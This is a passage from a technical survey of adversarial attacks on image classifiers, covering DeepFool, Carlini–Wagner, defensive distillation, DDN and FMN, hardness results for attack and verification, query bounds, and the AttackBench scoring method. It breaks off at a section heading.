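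A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation. At each step, the attacker replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to where that approximation reaches zero. Suppose an input has a single value of 0.9 and the score is x² − 0.25, which puts the boundary at 0.5. The score is 0.56 and its slope is 1.8, so the first step is 0.56/1.8 = 0.31 and leads to 0.589. The next two steps lead to 0.507 and 0.50004. The search can approach a boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In this example, that moves the input to 0.492, just past the boundary.

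With more than two classes, DeepFool calculates the distance to the boundary with every other class and steps towards the nearest boundary, which makes it an untargeted attack. It needs a gradient for each class, so one iteration on a ten-class network takes one forward and ten backward passes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that fewer than three iterations were usually enough, which comes to about 33 passes at most.

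Their timing comparison is dated because they ran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on a 2015 laptop and the ImageNet networks on a GTX 750 Ti, a cheap graphics card of the time. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation as a share of the image's ℓ2 length, followed by the time per image.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 0.11 s | 100%, 0.02 s | 25%, over 4 s |
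| Fully connected, MNIST | 11%, 0.05 s | 39%, 0.01 s | 12%, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 12%, 0.18 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0%, 0.22 s | 13%, 0.05 s | 3.9%, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27%, 0.51 s | 3.5%, 0.05 s | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 0.80 s | 4.7%, 0.08 s | not reported |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool produced slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and was more than 30 times faster on every network where they ran both. Their comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM is designed to keep the ℓ∞ change small rather than the ℓ2 change. They also used one ε per network, large enough to fool 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. When they measured in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were only two or three times smaller than FGSM's.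 On ImageNet, DeepFool took only about ten times as long as FGSM. Computing a separate gradient for each of the 1,000 classes would have taken far longer, so their implementation probably compared only some of the classes.

DeepFool's linear steps work poorly on some networks. When Rony and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations on an ordinary MNIST network, it found adversarial examples for only 75.4% of the images. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 appeared to be 93.1% under DeepFool, but it was 67.3% when Rony and colleagues kept the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks had found for each image.

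### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method in 2016 and rebuilt it. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),

where c now multiplies the penalty f instead of the distance. They tried seven penalties in combination with three ways of keeping the pixels valid, and chose the logit margin:

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of the target class, 0).

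For the image with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the penalty is 1.0 if the target is dog and 1.9 if it is fox. The penalty falls to zero when the target's logit matches the highest logit among the other classes, and after that the attacker only has to reduce the distance. An optional setting makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the others by a chosen margin.

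Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, gave the worst results of the seven loss functions Carlini and Wagner compared, with perturbations up to three times as large as the best. Its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original image, where the network is confident, and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, roughly a 500,000-fold increase. A loss weight c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the adversarial example, and the search overshoots.

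To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they replaced it with a new variable w:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid for any w. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = −1 gives 0.12. The attacker can then use any optimiser without clipping. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which computes each step from a running average of past gradients, and clipping pixels outside Adam's updates would make that average misleading.

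Finding c takes the most computation. In the linear example, as long as the score is positive, the best perturbation for a given c is −(c/2)w, where w stands for the weights. It lowers the score by 2.625c. With c = 0.2, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.375 and the label stays the same. The perturbation doesn't reach the boundary until c is about 0.34. An input with twice the score would need twice the c, so no single value suits every image. On a real network, a c that is too high also does harm, because the first steps follow the direction in which the penalty falls fastest, and distance has little effect on them. Rony and colleagues plotted the best values for MNIST images and found that they ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones.

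When comparing penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 Adam steps for each value. For one image and one target, that takes 200,000 gradients, or 400,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 20 passes for ten-step PGD. Much of this work added little, since they found that Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

The other two versions use the same idea. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least and runs it again on the remaining pixels, repeating until the ℓ2 attack fails. The ℓ∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% at a time. Penalising only the largest change works badly because the search jumps back and forth between two pixels whose changes are nearly equal.

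All three attacks succeeded on every image. Because the attacker had no limit on the perturbation, this 100% success rate can't be compared with a rate at a fixed ε, and the perturbation sizes matter more. The table shows their average ℓ2 lengths over 1,000 test images per dataset. The ImageNet network was Inception v3, and Carlini and Wagner picked its easiest and hardest targets from 100 randomly chosen classes.

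| Attack and target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, easiest class | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner, random wrong class | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Carlini–Wagner, hardest class | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

An ℓ2 length of 0.96, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each pixel value by about half a brightness step out of 255. Rounding to whole steps can undo an attack this small, so Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting a success and, where necessary, adjusted single pixels afterwards. The easiest-class figure for CIFAR-10 makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because their network was only 80% accurate and an image that it already misclassified needs no change.

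The extra computation helped less in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, when the target was a random wrong class, the average change was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for a simple iterative sign attack run at several values of ε. When the target was the easiest class, the simple attack found a smaller change, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact timings because they had written only some of the attacks to process hundreds of images in parallel. They said no attack took more than a few minutes per image, and theirs were usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Rony and colleagues later timed Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack with nine values of c and early stopping. For 1,000 images on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, it took 14 minutes on MNIST, 30 minutes on CIFAR-10 and over 35 hours on ImageNet. At about two minutes per ImageNet image, the attack is practical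 for making a single adversarial example, but the time is a serious obstacle for a researcher who needs thousands.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known because it broke defensive distillation, then a leading defence, though this result, too, is now mainly historical. In defensive distillation, the defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender sets T back to 1 when using the second network, which makes its logits about T times larger than normal. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482 with T = 100.

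The paper that introduced defensive distillation reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it worked against both FGSM and the saliency map attack. That same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made three small changes to a standard attack, including scaling the logits back down. The modified attack reached the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

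Defensive distillation was an early case of gradient masking. It produces logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and L-BFGS stops at its starting point. A penalty based on the logit margin still has a usable gradient because it is computed before the softmax. In their longer paper a month later, Carlini and Wagner reached 100% success on distilled networks in all three norms (L0, L2 and L∞), and L-BFGS worked again once they gave it this penalty.

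"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concludes that defensive distillation adds almost no value, though distillation did increase the size of the perturbation needed. When the target was a random wrong class, the average ℓ2 perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The attack still reached the target class as often as it did without distillation.

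### Methods without a search over c

Rony and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps a current length ε for the perturbation and adjusts it at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and take a step along it, with a length that doesn't depend on the gradient's size.
2. If the image before the step was adversarial, shrink ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
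3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε, clip any illegal pixels and repeat.

The attack takes the perturbation's direction from the gradient and adjusts its length, ε, according to the label, so the attacker doesn't have to tune a trade-off between perturbation size and misclassification. On the linear example, ε starts at 1, rises to 1.05 because the original input isn't adversarial, and then shrinks to 0.396 at step 20. The next reduction is too large, and the label reverts. After that, ε alternates between the two sides of the boundary and shrinks by 0.25% with each pair of steps, because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. By step 26, after 52 passes, the attack has found a perturbation of size 0.3933, compared with the true minimum of 0.3928.

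In the comparison with Carlini–Wagner, Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They averaged the perturbation lengths over successful attacks only and reported times for all 1,000 images.

| Dataset and attack | Gradients per image | Success | Average ℓ2 length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, full search | 54,007 | 100% | 1.40 | 857 s |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, one c | 100 | 99.4% | 1.59 | 1.7 s |
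| MNIST, DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.46 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, full search | 36,009 | 100% | 0.154 | 1,793 s |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, one c | 91 | 99.8% | 0.173 | 4.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner, full search | 21,309 | 100% | 0.469 | 127,756 s |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner, one c | 48 | 100% | 0.986 | 287 s |
| ImageNet, DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 594 s |

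On MNIST, DDN computed less than a five-hundredth as many gradients as the full Carlini–Wagner search, and its perturbations were about 4% longer. On the other two datasets they were shorter. A short Carlini–Wagner run with a single c looks acceptable here because any wrong label counts, but when Rony and colleagues required the hardest target class on MNIST, it succeeded 31.7% of the time, while DDN always succeeded. DeepFool remained competitive on ImageNet, where it fooled the classifier on 98.5% of the images with an average perturbation length of 0.380 and a median below DDN's, although DDN also had to round each image to 256 brightness levels.

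DDN works only in ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to all four norms with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin. It also allows the perturbation to be shorter than ε, because stretching it to that length every time would interfere with the search in norms such as ℓ0. Until it finds an adversarial example, FMN sets ε with DeepFool's formula, the margin divided by the size of its gradient, which gives 0.39 at the first step on the linear example. Afterwards it shrinks or grows ε by a percentage that falls towards zero, so the swings around the boundary die out. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version with interchangeable parts, starts with no limit on ε so that the first steps can explore freely.

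Pintor and colleagues tested the three ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 images per network, with about 1,000 forward passes per run. The table gives the median perturbation, followed by the average number of forward passes each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final result.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 (110) | 1.46 (12) | 1.41 (16) |
| MNIST, adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 4.22 (799) | 1.71 (136) | 1.23 (94) |
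| MNIST, adversarially trained in ℓ2 | 2.78 (335) | 2.56 (15) | 2.50 (16) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 0.67 (67) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |

These medians took more computation than the pass counts indicate, because Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result. They also invented FMN. *AttackBench*, which gives every attack the same budget and default settings, is a better guide to how the three rank.

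Of the two adversarially trained MNIST networks, the one trained in ℓ2 needs about twice as large a perturbation as the one trained in ℓ∞, yet FMN found it in about a sixth of the passes. Pintor and colleagues suspect that the ℓ∞-trained network has noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which slow the search down. A classifier can therefore take a lot of computation to attack without needing a large perturbation, and the reverse is also possible. Carlini–Wagner did worst on the ℓ∞-trained network, where its median was more than three times FMN's. Used alone with this budget, it would have greatly overestimated how far the images were from the boundary. Even FMN's 1.23 is only an upper bound, and finding the true minimum would require an exact solver.

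A minimum-norm attack can also be used in place of a fixed-limit attack. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, giving each attack 1,000 queries, counted as passes through the network. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images for ResNet18 and 66.2% for VGG16, while PGD, which takes the limit as an input, succeeded on 61.7% and 61.4%. In ℓ∞, the two attacks tied on VGG16, and FMN led by about four percentage points on ResNet18.

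## What theory and exact solvers say about the difficulty of attack

The attacks described so far are heuristics that give approximate answers, and there is good reason to believe that no fast method could give exact answers for every neural network. Yet on most networks with random weights, a single gradient step provably changes the label. Both results can hold because the hardness proofs concern worst-case networks rather than typical random ones.

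### Attack as a logic puzzle

The hardness results mostly concern ReLU networks, which combine additions and multiplications by constants with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that the attacker's basic question is NP-complete: given a ReLU network, an input x and a limit ε, does the network label any x′ within ε of x differently from x?

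NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Attack belongs to NP because anyone can check an adversarial example by measuring its distance from x and running the network on it. For ReLU networks, attack is also NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a quick method that worked on every ReLU network would solve all of those problems quickly too. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

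The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c), and the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Marro and Lombardi build the network as follows:

1. Give it one input per variable. Set every value of x to 0.5 and let ε be 0.5 in ℓ∞, so that the attacker can reach any point with values between 0 and 1.
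2. Treat an input above 0.5 as true and any other input as false.
3. Compute the formula with ReLUs. For example, "not a" is 1 − a, and "a and b" is a test of whether a + b reaches 2. ReLUs can perform such tests exactly because inputs have limited precision, which leaves a small gap between neighbouring values.
4. Output class 1 if the formula is true and the input isn't x itself, and class 0 otherwise.

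The network assigns x to class 0, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. In the example, the input (1, 0, 0) is adversarial. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible assignments, and the network's output is flat around nearly all of them, so the gradient does not help the attacker. The result also holds for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms and for targeted attacks.

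Even approximating the minimum distance to an adversarial example is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound on the minimum ℓ1 distance that is always within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

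*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that hard networks are not just isolated cases that a small disturbance would make easy. According to the summary in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), exact verification stays hard after independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The original network may have been constructed to be hard, so the theorem doesn't tell us how hard trained networks are.

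### Why defence may be harder, and how to reverse this

A defender who trains a robust classifier must determine whether any parameters give every x′ within ε of x the same label as x. Even checking one choice of parameters is hard, because it requires ruling out every adversarial example. Questions of this form, which ask whether there is an A such that every B passes a quick test, make up the class Σ2P. Computer scientists widely conjecture that the hardest of them would remain hard even with an instant solver for every NP problem.

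Marro and Lombardi proved that finding robust parameters is Σ2P-complete, even for a single input. The proof is similar to the one for attack, but some of the formula's variables become network parameters and the rest become inputs. The parameters in this construction can only be 0 or 1. Without some restriction, the defender could choose parameters that give every input the same label, which would make the classifier robust but useless.

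Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences, such as defensive distillation. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because attack is also hard in the worst case, yet PGD routinely succeeds. Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't by itself mean that defenders will struggle in practice. They reply that Σ2P-complete logic problems are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems, and they conjecture that the same is true of robust training. They also list simpler advantages for the attacker, who can study the finished model and work on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

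The asymmetry applies to defences built in during training. Marro and Lombardi devised Counter-Attack to show that a defence at prediction time can reverse it. Counter-Attack runs an attack on every input, and if the attack finds a differently labelled point within ε, the system flags the input instead of answering. This works because distance is symmetric. If x′ is an adversarial example within ε of x, then x is a differently labelled point within ε of x′, so an exact attack on x′ will find x or another such point.

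To get past Counter-Attack, an attacker has to use a perturbation larger than ε and find a mislabelled x′ with no differently labelled point within ε of it. That problem is Σ2P-complete, while running the defence only requires solving an NP-hard one. Solving an NP-hard problem for every user's input still takes a lot of computation, and the defence also flags ordinary inputs that lie within ε of a boundary. If the defence uses a heuristic attack instead of an exact one, every input it flags still lies within ε of a boundary, but some adversarial examples get through. Marro and Lombardi present Counter-Attack as a proof of concept and expect it to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker's perturbation limit is much larger than ε.

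### Classifiers with fast exact attacks

The hardness proof relies on a network that can compute any logical formula, and simpler classifiers can be much easier to attack. For a linear classifier, the FGSM step is an exact ℓ∞ attack. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) notes that such an attack takes time proportional to the number of input features.

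A degree-2 polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a polynomial whose terms multiply at most two features, such as x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 1. How hard it is to attack depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the attacker has to maximise a quadratic within a ball. This is the trust region problem, and *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (2020) notes that it can be solved in polynomial time by converting it to an equivalent convex problem. Under ℓ∞, the ball becomes a cube whose number of corners doubles with each extra feature, and finding the exact answer is NP-hard.

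Awasthi and colleagues therefore offer an approximate ℓ∞ attack for these classifiers. It replaces each unknown number with a vector, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, and then uses random draws to turn the vectors back into numbers, some of which come out too large. With high probability, the attack either certifies that no adversarial example exists within ε or finds one within Cε√(log n), where n is the number of inputs and C is a constant. For a 784-pixel image, √(log n) is about 2.6, so the example may be well outside the limit. They also give evidence that a much smaller factor is unlikely.

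### Random networks and a single gradient step

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with a fixed number of layers and independent Gaussian weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for most such networks and any non-zero input x chosen in advance, an attacker who follows the gradient, either continuously or in many small steps, will change the label within an ℓ2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values and logarithmic factors are ignored.

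For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough. Their network has k hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)),

where each w is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The label is the sign of f(x). If x has length √d, three things are true with high probability:

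- The output f(x) is no larger than a constant, because the random terms mostly cancel out.
- The length of the gradient is at least a constant.
- The gradient hardly changes as long as the attacker moves much less than √d.

The network therefore behaves almost like a linear classifier near x. Suppose f(x) is 0.8 and the gradient has length 0.5. A step of length 1.6 against the gradient brings the output to about zero, and a slightly longer step changes the label. With 10,000 input coordinates, x has length 100, so the step is about 1.6% of the length of x.

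For smooth activation functions, the theorem covers any width less than exponential in d, provided the network isn't very small. For ReLU, the width must be at least about d log² d, and the theorem as stated allows widths up to roughly exp(d^0.24). Widths close to d and exponential widths remained open for ReLU. For ReLU, the attacker could also use a direction that depends only on the weights, so it could be computed once and reused on many inputs.

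Later work covers more kinds of network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) analyses a gradient step on random two-layer networks with a wider range of activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step works with probability at least 0.95 on random convolutional networks. Their proof requires a constant number of layers, widths that don't increase too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

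The predicted distance is close to what attacks find on some trained networks. For a colour image with 150,528 values, 1/√d is 0.26%, and DeepFool's average perturbations on two ImageNet networks were 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's length. For CIFAR-10, the prediction is 1.8%, and DeepFool's averages were 2.3% and 3.0%. The match is worse on MNIST, where the prediction is 3.6% and the averages were 11% and 20%. The theorems don't specify the constants, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even digits. They scaled 1,000 images to length 28, and for most of them gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units.

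Training can still make a network behave very differently from a random one. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network withstood FGSM, which also takes a single gradient step. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge such networks and say that explaining them theoretically remains a challenge.

### Why exact solvers don't scale

A ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear within any region of inputs where every ReLU keeps the same state. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can efficiently find the smallest perturbation within one such region. The true minimum is the smallest result over all regions, of which there can be an enormous number.

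Exact solvers represent the state of each ReLU with a binary variable and search the combinations, discarding groups that can't contain a better answer. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the allowed set needs no variable, so the search gets harder as ε grows and more ReLUs can switch. With 300 uncertain ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take a few hours on one example for a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Solvers can also attack ensembles of decision trees exactly.

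Better software can help on particular networks, but only up to a limit in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For a two-layer network with n hidden neurons and d inputs, simple enumeration takes time that grows roughly as nᵈ. They proved that this running time is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

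Defenders can save time by computing a lower bound on the minimum distance instead of its exact value. Weng and colleagues enclose each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two parallel lines, then propagate the resulting bounds through the network. On small networks, their lower bounds were a half to a third of Reluplex's exact distances and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. The method also handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. The true minimum lies between such a lower bound and the distance found by a successful attack.

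### How close heuristic attacks come to the true minimum

Marro and Lombardi used an exact solver, MIPVerify, to measure how much heuristic attacks overestimate the minimum ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained three small architectures, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, in three ways: normally, with PGD adversarial training, and with a version of adversarial training designed to make the networks easier for the solver to analyze. They attacked 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images with seven heuristic methods and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. They published the exact and heuristic examples as the UG100 dataset.

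The table shows the average overestimate across the nine networks for each dataset, using the faster of two groups of attack settings. Attacks that require an ε were run at many values of ε. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random uniform noise | 522% | 1,618% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
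| Carlini–Wagner | 23% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel & Bethge | 19% | 51% |
| PGD | 16% | 20% |
| Basic iterative method | 12% | 19% |
| Closest of all seven | 4.65% | 2.04% |

The pool of attacks did much better than most of the attacks did alone because different attacks failed on different images. Removing FGSM and random noise did not change the average. Removing Brendel & Bethge raised the MNIST figure to 7.93%, and removing DeepFool raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 4.00%. Slower, more thorough settings gave 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, so more computation had little effect. The faster settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the full study, including the solver, the slower attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours.

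For all six architectures, the pool overestimated the distance more on the adversarially trained network than on the normally trained one. The largest gap was on an MNIST network, where the overestimate was 5.43% with normal training and 9.50% with adversarial training. Estimates based on attacks may therefore slightly overstate how much adversarial training improves robustness.

These figures leave out the cases the solver couldn't finish. With a two-hour limit on its main run for each image, it failed to find the exact minimum in 11.95% of MNIST cases and 16.30% of CIFAR-10 cases, and the heuristics may do worse on those. The number of parameters did not reliably predict how hard a network was for the solver. Among the normally trained MNIST networks, it solved 95.4% of cases on one with 79,510 parameters and 100 ReLUs, but only 74.6% on one with 2,674 parameters and 256 ReLUs. The CIFAR-10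 networks were also inaccurate by current standards, classifying at most 55.8% of ordinary images correctly. The experiment is strong evidence that a varied pool of attacks comes within a few per cent of the true minimum on small networks, but the gap may be different on large ones.

### Lower bounds on queries

A black-box attacker has to learn about the classifier before attacking it. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) examines how many queries an attacker with unlimited computing power needs to do this. The attacker knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. Each query returns only a label. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for perturbing every possible input. In the standard definition, the attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack.

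The general bound on the number of queries comes from counting. With two classes, an attacker can distinguish at most 2^q cases from q answers. If any single perturbation rule works against only one in a million of the classifiers training might have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to choose the right rule. Attacks therefore take more queries when a classifier's boundary depends heavily on the particular training set.

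Głuch and Urbanke, for example, studied a nearest-neighbour classifier with two classes placed on parallel line segments in the plane. They showed that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training points. The result assumes that the attacker has to reach a fixed share of the white-box error, but the theorem doesn't give a number for that share. Finding the boundary near one training point gives the attacker almost no information about the boundary far away, so the attacker has to explore all of it. Two binary searches would approximately locate a straight-line boundary, however many training points there were. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest neighbours behaves similarly in higher dimensions.

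Głuch and Urbanke's other main example is a neural network with a quadratic activation function, trained to separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions, such a network had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but about half of the points had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.18. The network's output is a degree-2 polynomial, so an attacker with the weights can solve the ℓ2 problem in polynomial time. They argue that an attacker without the weights needs a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension d. They proved this for a simplified error region and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. The network's boundary has about d² parameters, so they expect around d² queries to be enough.

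These bounds apply to an attacker who wants a rule for the whole data distribution, so they don't show how many queries it takes to alter one particular image. They also depend on the training set staying secret. If the learning algorithm is deterministic, an attacker who has the training set can train an identical copy of the classifier and attack that without querying the original.

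## Benchmarks that give every attack the same computing budget

Most comparisons in the previous sections came from people who had invented one of the attacks, and few gave every attack the same number of passes. Independent comparisons can also be hard to interpret. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner against five networks, from a small fully connected one to VGG11. They reported accuracy, misclassification rate and F1-score, which combines two kinds of classification error, and found that simpler networks sometimes resisted the attacks better than complex ones.

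None of these three measures includes the number of passes or the size of the perturbation. FGSM takes two passes and limits the size of the perturbation, while a full Carlini–Wagner search can take hundreds of thousands of passes and sets no such limit. A higher misclassification rate may therefore only reflect more computation or a larger perturbation. Zarras et al. also recommend customising each attack's parameters for each architecture. That makes sense for an attacker, but a tester who gives one network more steps or a larger ε than another can no longer tell which network is harder to attack.

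### How AttackBench works

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove these differences. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taking the code from the attacks' inventors and from six public software libraries. They ran the attacks without a target class on four ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained, and on five CIFAR-10 networks:

- **Undefended:** a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images.
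- **Certified:** a network trained so that its owner can prove some of its robustness, with 39.0% accuracy.
- **Calibrated:** a network adversarially trained to resist kinds of attack it has not seen, with 89.9% accuracy.
- **Masking:** a network whose defence relies on gradient masking, with 65.5% accuracy.
- **Extra data:** a network adversarially trained on additional generated images, with 92.4% accuracy.

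Every attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. After 2,000, it returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the run, because many attack implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was smaller.

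AttackBench compares attacks by the distance they need to move an image, so a fixed-limit attack needs an extra search for the smallest limit at which it succeeds. In ℓ∞, the search starts at a limit of 1/255 and doubles it after each failure or halves it after each success. Once it has one limit that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tests the midpoint. For example, if an attack needs a limit of 2.7/255 to fool the network on an image, it fails at 1/255 and 2, succeeds at 4 and 3, fails at 2.5 and succeeds at 2.75. The search usually tests ten limits, which leaves about 200 passes, or 100 gradient steps, for each.

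### The optimality score

Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by a score based on the area under the robust-accuracy curve. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance d for one of n images, the network still classifies that image correctly at every ε below d. The image therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and width d to the area. The total area is the average distance over all n images, counting the distance as zero for any image the network misclassified before the attack.

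The area needs an upper end, which is ε₀, the smallest limit at which the best results of all the attacks together leave no image correctly classified. Any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀. If the network's ordinary accuracy is ρ, an attack that never works leaves an area of ρε₀. The score is the reduction an attack achieves as a share of the reduction achieved by the combined best results:

score = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best results).

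For example, take five images, one of which the network already gets wrong, and measure distances in brightness steps out of 255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area up to ε₀ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all attacks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Attack A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.2 |

Here ρ is 0.8 and ρε₀ is 3.2, so attack A scores (3.2 − 2.2)/(3.2 − 2.0), or 83%. The published ranking uses the average score over all the networks for a dataset.

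A score of 100% means that an attack matched the pool's best result on every image, though that result may still be larger than the true minimum. The score also depends heavily on the hardest image. If we add a sixth image with a distance of 40 for both rows, ε₀ rises to 40 and attack A's score rises to 98%, although its results on the first five images don't change. On the extra-data network, the ℓ∞ curves run to about 0.25, eight times the usual limit of 8/255, so a gap of one or two points in the score may correspond to a larger gap at the limits researchers normally use.

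### Scores, passes and seconds on CIFAR-10

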